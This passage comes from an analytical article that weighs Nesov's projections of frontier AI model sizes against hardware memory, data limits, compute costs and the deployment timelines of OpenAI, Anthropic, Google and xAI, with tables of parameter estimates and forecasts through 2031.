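| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 30x | 442 trillion |
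| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 30x | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 30x | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 30x | 2,900 trillion |

Hardware was the tightest limit in 2024, when the best model for the available computation was more than three times too large to serve well. In 2027 the hardware has room for 8x sparsity but not for 30x, which would take 96 trillion parameters. With Kyber racks in 2028, the 240-trillion-parameter model would use little more than half of the 442 trillion parameters the hardware allows, so the size of the training run becomes the tighter limit. Model size grows 24-fold from 2026 to 2028 because active parameters grow sixfold and sparsity nearly fourfold. Nesov guessed that the model would improve about as much as it would from 20 times as much pretraining computation.

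Limited data restricts how much of the remaining space more sparsity can fill. Sparser models need more training tokens per active parameter, and Nesov expects data to run short from 2027. Nesov assumes that a company can find 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. With unlimited data, the ideal 2028 training run would use 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times what is available. Nesov splits this shortfall equally between enlarging the model and repeating the data, so the model becomes √4.5, or 2.1, times as large, with 7.9 trillion active parameters, and trains on the data 2.1 times. By 2031 the shortfall is 15-fold, and the model is about four times as large as it would be with unlimited data.

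Nesov based this rule loosely on a May 2026 paper, probably *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues. They found that repeated data causes overfitting, especially in larger models, and that beyond some point a larger model trained for fewer passes does better. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The second model was clearly better and 3.1 times as large, almost exactly the √10 that Nesov's rule would give. In the two smaller tests, however, their law gave models only 1.8 and 2.5 times as large as the Chinchilla law did, less than an equal split would give.

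Later work gives more reason to doubt the rule. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that with a fixed amount of unique data, the best model size and the best number of passes both grow roughly with the square root of computation. Under Nesov's rule, size grows with the power 0.75 and passes with the power 0.25. If Chai and Xiong's result held for Nesov's far larger MoE models, the 2028 model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 110 trillion in total, instead of 240 trillion, and would train on its data 4.5 times. They also found that past five or six passes in their small models, extra computation made results worse however they divided it between model size and passes, which would limit useful model size.

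Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a similar problem with the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues. On 100 million tokens, results got worse when training used more than about 10¹⁹ operations. They fixed this by adjusting the training settings as models grew and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. A company short of data might therefore do better to train several models than a single giant one.

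The amount of data is also uncertain. A commenter pointed out that outsiders don't know how much AI companies have, and that images, video and code from users could add a lot. With 400 trillion unique tokens, Nesov's rule would give about 170 trillion total parameters in 2028. The disputed ratio of tokens to parameters matters less when data is scarce. Doubling the ratio would make the 2028 model only 16% smaller.

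The 2028 figure also depends on Kyber racks arriving on time. If they are as late as SemiAnalysis reported, a company could use ordinary Rubin racks and 8x sparsity instead. The same formulas then give 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion total parameters, below the limit of 83 trillion.

### The objection that smaller models are improving fast enough

All of this assumes that companies will want models as large as their hardware allows. In the comments on *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), Lukasz Chajdas doubted this because companies seemed able to get much more out of far fewer parameters and to improve small models faster. He noted that the Chinese company MiniMax had made its M2 model much smaller than M1, and that Alibaba's Qwen-Next, with 80 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as an older Qwen model with 235 billion. He would not have been surprised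 if DeepSeek-V4 were also smaller than its predecessor.

Nesov replied that progress in small models doesn't make large ones less feasible. Large models looked unimpressive in 2025 partly because the hardware made them slow, expensive and hard to train with RLVR. A run on 100,000 H100s was already enough to train a model with about 1 trillion active parameters, so a company whose models had fewer than 1 trillion total parameters was limited by memory and would probably build larger ones once it could. Chinese companies had too little compute to train many active parameters, but they still filled the available memory with inactive ones.

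DeepSeek's next large model, V4-Pro, supports Nesov because it has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. But Chajdas's economic case is stronger than these examples suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that when a company spends most of its money on serving a model, it does better to train a smaller one on more data than the compute-optimal amount. Meta did this when it trained Llama 3 70B with far more computation than Llama 2 70B but kept the size the same. Nesov accepted part of this point, since the cost of input tokens gives companies a reason to keep active parameters down, but this favors sparser models more than smaller ones.

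Chajdas also suggested that a shift of computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning could favor smaller models. Nesov answered that reinforcement learning must have its own best model size, but that researchers had not yet worked it out. The projections use the pretraining optimum.

### Three views of Nvidia's racks

Nesov's view of what Nvidia's racks could serve changed twice in a little over a year.

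| When | Nesov's view |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | A 72-chip Blackwell rack is roughly sufficient for the models that are compute-optimal on $30 billion Blackwell systems |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia systems won't serve 30 trillion total parameters efficiently until late 2028 or 2029, when companies have enough Rubin Ultra racks; Google's Ironwood can do so from late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | Four ordinary Rubin racks in sequence can serve up to 83 trillion in 2027 |

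Nesov's first and last views are compatible. The 10-trillion-parameter model that is compute-optimal in 2026 fits in one GB200 rack, as Nesov had expected in spring 2025. In late 2025 Nesov was considering a larger model, because about 3 trillion active parameters are compute-optimal for a one-gigawatt site, and sparsity could bring the total to 30 trillion.

Nesov did change his mind about whether Rubin racks can serve such a model. In FP8, with half of the memory free for cache, 30 trillion parameters need 60 TB of HBM, or three Rubin racks. FP4 halves that, but it can't fully explain the change, because Nesov had already assumed FP4 in another comment, which still used the 2025 rack names and put the limit for one Rubin rack at 20 trillion parameters. The larger change was that he calculated how long each pass takes. Rubin's memory is so fast that a request can go through four racks in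 less time than it needs for two GB200 racks. Even in FP8, four racks would allow 41 trillion parameters, which is enough to overturn the late-2025 view.

The new calculation also qualifies Nesov's original claim. Rubin's limit is four times GB300's although both have the same amount of memory per rack, so memory speed matters too.

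## What the hardware implied for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

Nesov's size limits apply to a company only once it has enough of the hardware to serve all its users. In late 2025 Nesov estimated that customers can first rent a new system in the cloud 6 to 9 months after the first deliveries, and that building enough for a large user base takes another 12 to 18 months, or 18 to 27 months in total. Until then, a company must either keep the main model it offers to everyone small enough for older hardware or restrict a larger one with high prices or usage limits.

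### From first deliveries to a large user base

Nvidia's roadmap listed the GB200 NVL72 rack for 2024, and cloud companies announced meaningful access around spring 2025. In November 2025, Nesov counted about 200 megawatts of these racks at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and 300 megawatts at Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. He expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt by about summer 2026, two years after the date on the roadmap.

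A reader asked why companies couldn't put new chips into a proven rack design. Nesov answered that the main limit is the capacity of factories and construction crews. They can't build everything at once, so the first fifth of the systems is ready long before the rest. A complicated design delays both the first racks and the last. The early racks are too few to serve everyone, but a company can use them for reinforcement learning on the model that the later racks will serve.

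*GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) gives dates that fit a long delay. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on GB200, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, trained entirely on GB200, in February 2026. These dates concern training, so they don't directly show how long a company needs before it can serve all its users.

Nesov compared the 500 megawatts of racks with a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts in September 2025 just to run its models for users. That estimate looks high, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and attributes about half of its compute spending to research, which leaves a little under a gigawatt for users. Even if OpenAI had used all the racks Nesov counted, they would still have covered only about half of that lower figure.

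### What a gigawatt costs

Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* breaks down the cost of a one-gigawatt site, which would hold about 5,500 GB200 racks with 400,000 chips.

| Part of the site | Purchase cost | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | $10–15 billion | 10–15 years | $1–2 billion |
| Servers, networking and labor | $30–35 billion | 5 years | $6–7 billion |
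| Electricity and maintenance | – | – | $2–2.5 billion |
| Total | $40–50 billion | – | $9–11 billion |

An AI company that rents the site usually has to commit for five years so that the owner of the chips can recover their cost. The contract comes to $45–55 billion, or $55–65 billion with a profit for the cloud provider. News reports may therefore put the same gigawatt at $10 billion for one year of use, $30 billion for the computing hardware, $45 billion for the whole site or $60 billion for the full contract.

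The chips' useful life may be shorter than five years. Lockwood cites an analysis in which a chip's computing time loses 70–80% of its value in two years, and slow installation uses up part of that period. But rental prices rose during the 2026 shortage. Nesov's figure for renting a gigawatt of GB300 racks, counting only the computing equipment's power, rose from $13 billion to $15.6 billion a year.

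Nesov used the breakdown to interpret Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google, which the companies valued at "tens of billions of dollars" for "over a gigawatt". He thought this could mean about 1.2 gigawatts for five years at $12 billion a year. Anthropic had announced up to a million TPUs. If all million were Ironwood chips, they would perform 4.6 × 10²¹ FP8 operations per second, compared with 2 × 10²¹ for the 400,000 chips at Abilene. They would also come in groups with more than twice the memory of Nvidia's racks.

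### The rankings of June and late 2025

In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), Nesov asked which companies had enough hardware with large scale-up worlds for leading models. For 2025, that meant about 100,000 chips in GB200 racks, costing $7–11 billion. Only Google, with its TPU pods, and OpenAI, with the first phase of Abilene, clearly qualified. Anthropic had plenty of computing power through Amazon's Project Rainier, whose 400,000 Trainium 2 chips equaled about 250,000 H100s. But Nesov described Trainium 2's scale-up world as "only a bit larger" than the H100's, and thought Anthropic might get GB200 racks through Amazon instead.

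By the end of the year, Nesov thought Google and Anthropic were ahead. He thought that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 probably had several trillion parameters each and ran on Trillium and Trainium 2 Ultra, while OpenAI still served most of its users from eight-chip servers. He expected OpenAI to catch up during 2026 as its Nvidia racks arrived, then fall behind again once Google and Anthropic had gigawatts of Ironwood, and stay behind until Rubin Ultra racks became plentiful in late 2028 or 2029. To avoid that wait, OpenAI would need TPUs or something comparable at gigawatt scale.

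One reason for the reversal is that Nesov underrated Trainium in the June post. Amazon offers Trainium 2 in groups of 16 chips and, in the Ultra version, 64. "Only a bit larger" fits the smaller group, but by October Nesov was describing Project Rainier as using the Ultra, which has more than nine times the memory of an H100 server. The other reason is the deployment delay. Between June and late 2025, Nesov's main question shifted from who could train models on large groups of chips to who could serve those models to everyone.

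The evidence supports the later ranking for Google and Anthropic. Patel and colleagues say the two companies trained and ran Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 mostly on TPUs and Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium 2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%.

OpenAI's disadvantage is less certain. Epoch AI assumes 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Because a Blackwell chip draws more power and computes about 2.5 times as fast, Blackwell would have accounted for about half of the fleet's power, or more than 900 megawatts, and 63% of its computing speed. That would have been nearly enough to serve all of OpenAI's users if the company did its research on older chips. However, the ratio comes from Nvidia's overall sales rather than OpenAI's records, and some of those Blackwell chips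 were probably in eight-chip servers.

Anthropic's advantage was the size of its groups of chips rather than its total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

xAI had less computing power than any of them, but Nesov thought its smaller user base could be an advantage. Suppose that in January 2026 both xAI and OpenAI had finished training a model with 6 trillion parameters. xAI would have enough GB200 racks to offer it to all its users at a reasonable speed and price, while OpenAI would have to ration it. Nesov expected xAI to do this with Grok 5 in early 2026.

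That date seems to have slipped, because later in 2026 Nesov cited xAI's head, Elon Musk, as saying that the company was still training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters. xAI had spare capacity but rented much of it to a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

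### Size estimates for Opus, GPT-5 and other models

Few of the sizes in this table come from the company that made the model.

| Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 500 billion | Musk | Disclosed by its maker |
| xAI models in training in 2026 | 6 and 10 trillion | Musk | Disclosed by their maker |
| Claude Sonnet | About 1 trillion | Musk | A competitor's estimate |
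| Claude Opus | About 5 trillion | Musk | A competitor's estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 3 trillion | Nesov | Inferred from hardware |
| GPT-5 | 300–900 billion | Nesov | Inferred from hardware and quality |
| GPT-5 | About 2 trillion | A LessWrong commenter | Inferred from hardware and quality |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 10 trillion | Nesov | Inferred from training compute |

For his Opus 4 figure, Nesov assumes that Anthropic designed the model for Trainium 2 Ultra. Using half of that system's 6 TB of memory for weights allows 3 trillion parameters in FP8. Musk's 5 trillion would fill five-sixths of the memory in FP8, so it fits Nesov's reasoning only if Anthropic stores most weights in about half a byte each. The chief scientist of an AI assistant startup estimated size from how much factual knowledge a model has, and got 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6. That is closer to Musk's figure than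 to Nesov's, but the method is reliable only if closed models store knowledge about as efficiently as the open models used to calibrate it.

Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as Opus 4 and ran faster, which a commenter took as a sign that Anthropic had made the model much smaller. Nesov thought it could be the same size. On this view, Opus 4 was slow and expensive because Anthropic didn't yet have enough Trainium 2 Ultra systems, and by the time of Opus 4.5 it did. The public facts fit both explanations.

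The longest dispute concerned GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Nesov reasoned that computing power was scarce and demand hard to predict, so OpenAI had to be able to run its flagship model profitably on every kind of server, including older ones. A model with 300 billion parameters would fit on an A100 or H100 server. OpenAI would have to serve a 900-billion-parameter model less efficiently, as Chinese companies do with models of about that size. Nesov doubted that OpenAI needed anything larger to reach GPT-5's quality, because OpenAI had more computing power for training than those companies.

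The commenter thought the model more likely had 2 trillion total parameters and 100 billion active ones, and disagreed that the flagship had to run on all of OpenAI's chips. The commenter read Epoch AI's data as showing that Microsoft's Azure cloud had five units of Blackwell computing power for every four of Hopper in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI could therefore run GPT-5 on Blackwell and use the older chips for research, image generation and earlier models, which were still getting more use than GPT-5 on some outside services in September. If demand exceeded expectations, OpenAI could send free users to a smaller model.

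The Azure ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's chip count by assigning the company a share of Nvidia's sales, about 21% of data-center revenue. The ratio therefore mostly reflects what Nvidia sold to all its customers. Chips also take weeks or months to install after a sale, so Blackwell probably made up a smaller share of Azure's working chips when GPT-5 came out than the ratio indicates.

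Memory limits are a problem for both the commenter's estimate and Nesov's. The commenter assumed that OpenAI served GPT-5 in FP8, but 2 trillion FP8 weights need 2 TB, which is more than a B200 server holds. In FP4 they would fit, with about a third of the memory left for KV cache. Nesov's half-of-memory rule allows 1.5 trillion FP4 weights on a B200 server, well above his upper estimate of 900 billion. GPT-5's likely size therefore depends on which number format OpenAI used and how much Blackwell hardware it could reserve for the model, and OpenAI has published neither.

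### The forecasts by December 2026

In late 2025 Nesov suggested that Google and Anthropic might have flagships with tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026 or early 2027, and named Gemini 4 and Opus 5 as candidates. In 2026 he became more cautious. Larger models were technically possible, but he thought companies would want experience with models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters before paying for one several times bigger.

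Nesov's later estimates for Anthropic's models count against the original forecast. He estimates that Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters and thinks Opus 5 is a smaller model, probably trained on Mythos 5's outputs. Anthropic hasn't confirmed either point. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 4, so nobody outside the company can say whether the forecast was right about Google.

Anthropic also turned out not to need Ironwood for its largest models. A commenter pointed out that customers could use Mythos Preview through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which don't use TPUs. Nesov agreed that GB300 racks could serve it well and guessed that smaller systems such as Trainium 2 Ultra would be perhaps half as efficient, not a tenth. Anthropic expanded its contracts with both Google and Amazon by several gigawatts in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the new capacity will take years to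 arrive. There is no public figure for how much Ironwood hardware Anthropic already uses.

OpenAI's expected recovery in 2026 is also hard to judge, because the company released GPT-6 without giving its size. Nesov had thought OpenAI could release a counterpart to Mythos once it had enough GB300 racks, and a reader had passed on a rumor that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI was adding capacity quickly, and Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and about 1.4 a year earlier. If those forecasts are right, Anthropic has caught up in total power, although in June 2025 Nesov had thought that only Google and OpenAI could clearly afford the 2026 systems.

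OpenAI also signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Epoch AI doesn't say whether the Google deal includes TPUs, and it still describes OpenAI's fleet as mostly Nvidia. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has the gigawatts of TPUs that Nesov thought it would need.

Nesov withdrew his speculation that Nvidia would have a system of eight connected racks ready for large-scale construction in 2027. SemiAnalysis (2026) discussed such a system, the new NVL576, in its report on Nvidia's March 2026 conference. Nesov learned from the report that the system would use Rubin Ultra chips and would probably cost too much to sell in large numbers, even in 2028. He went back to expecting single Kyber racks in 2028.

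Those racks may be late too. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* describes the delay reported by SemiAnalysis as an opening for AMD and Google. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA CFO declares Vera Rubin on track as rival AI chips loom* (2026) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying on 17 November 2026 that "our roadmap is on track". But Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that a similar Nvidia statement in July could have referred to either the original schedule or a revised one. If Kyber first ships in 2028, Nesov's 2025 estimate of the lag after first shipment implies that no company could serve a large user base with it before mid-2029. Nesov still thinks models with 240 trillion parameters will be feasible by the end of 2028, because other systems could replace Kyber. One is Google's TPU 8i, with 295 TB per pod, which he expects to be widely installed in 2027.

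Ordinary Rubin racks matter more for OpenAI's position in the near term, since Nesov now calculates that four of them in sequence can serve models with tens of trillions of parameters. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter. In Nesov's cost breakdown, Nvidia's servers account for about $20 billion of a one-gigawatt site, so that revenue corresponds to roughly a gigawatt of Rubin hardware across all customers.

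Whether that is fast enough for 2027 depends on which of Nesov's two estimates of the delay is right, and it is too early to tell. For his mid-2026 size limits, he assumed that enough hardware is in place a year after a system's release, which would be late 2027 for Rubin. His 2025 estimate of 18 to 27 months after first deliveries would make it 2028. In that case, OpenAI could trail Google and Anthropic through 2027, as Nesov first predicted, but only if those two companies use their TPUs to serve larger models.
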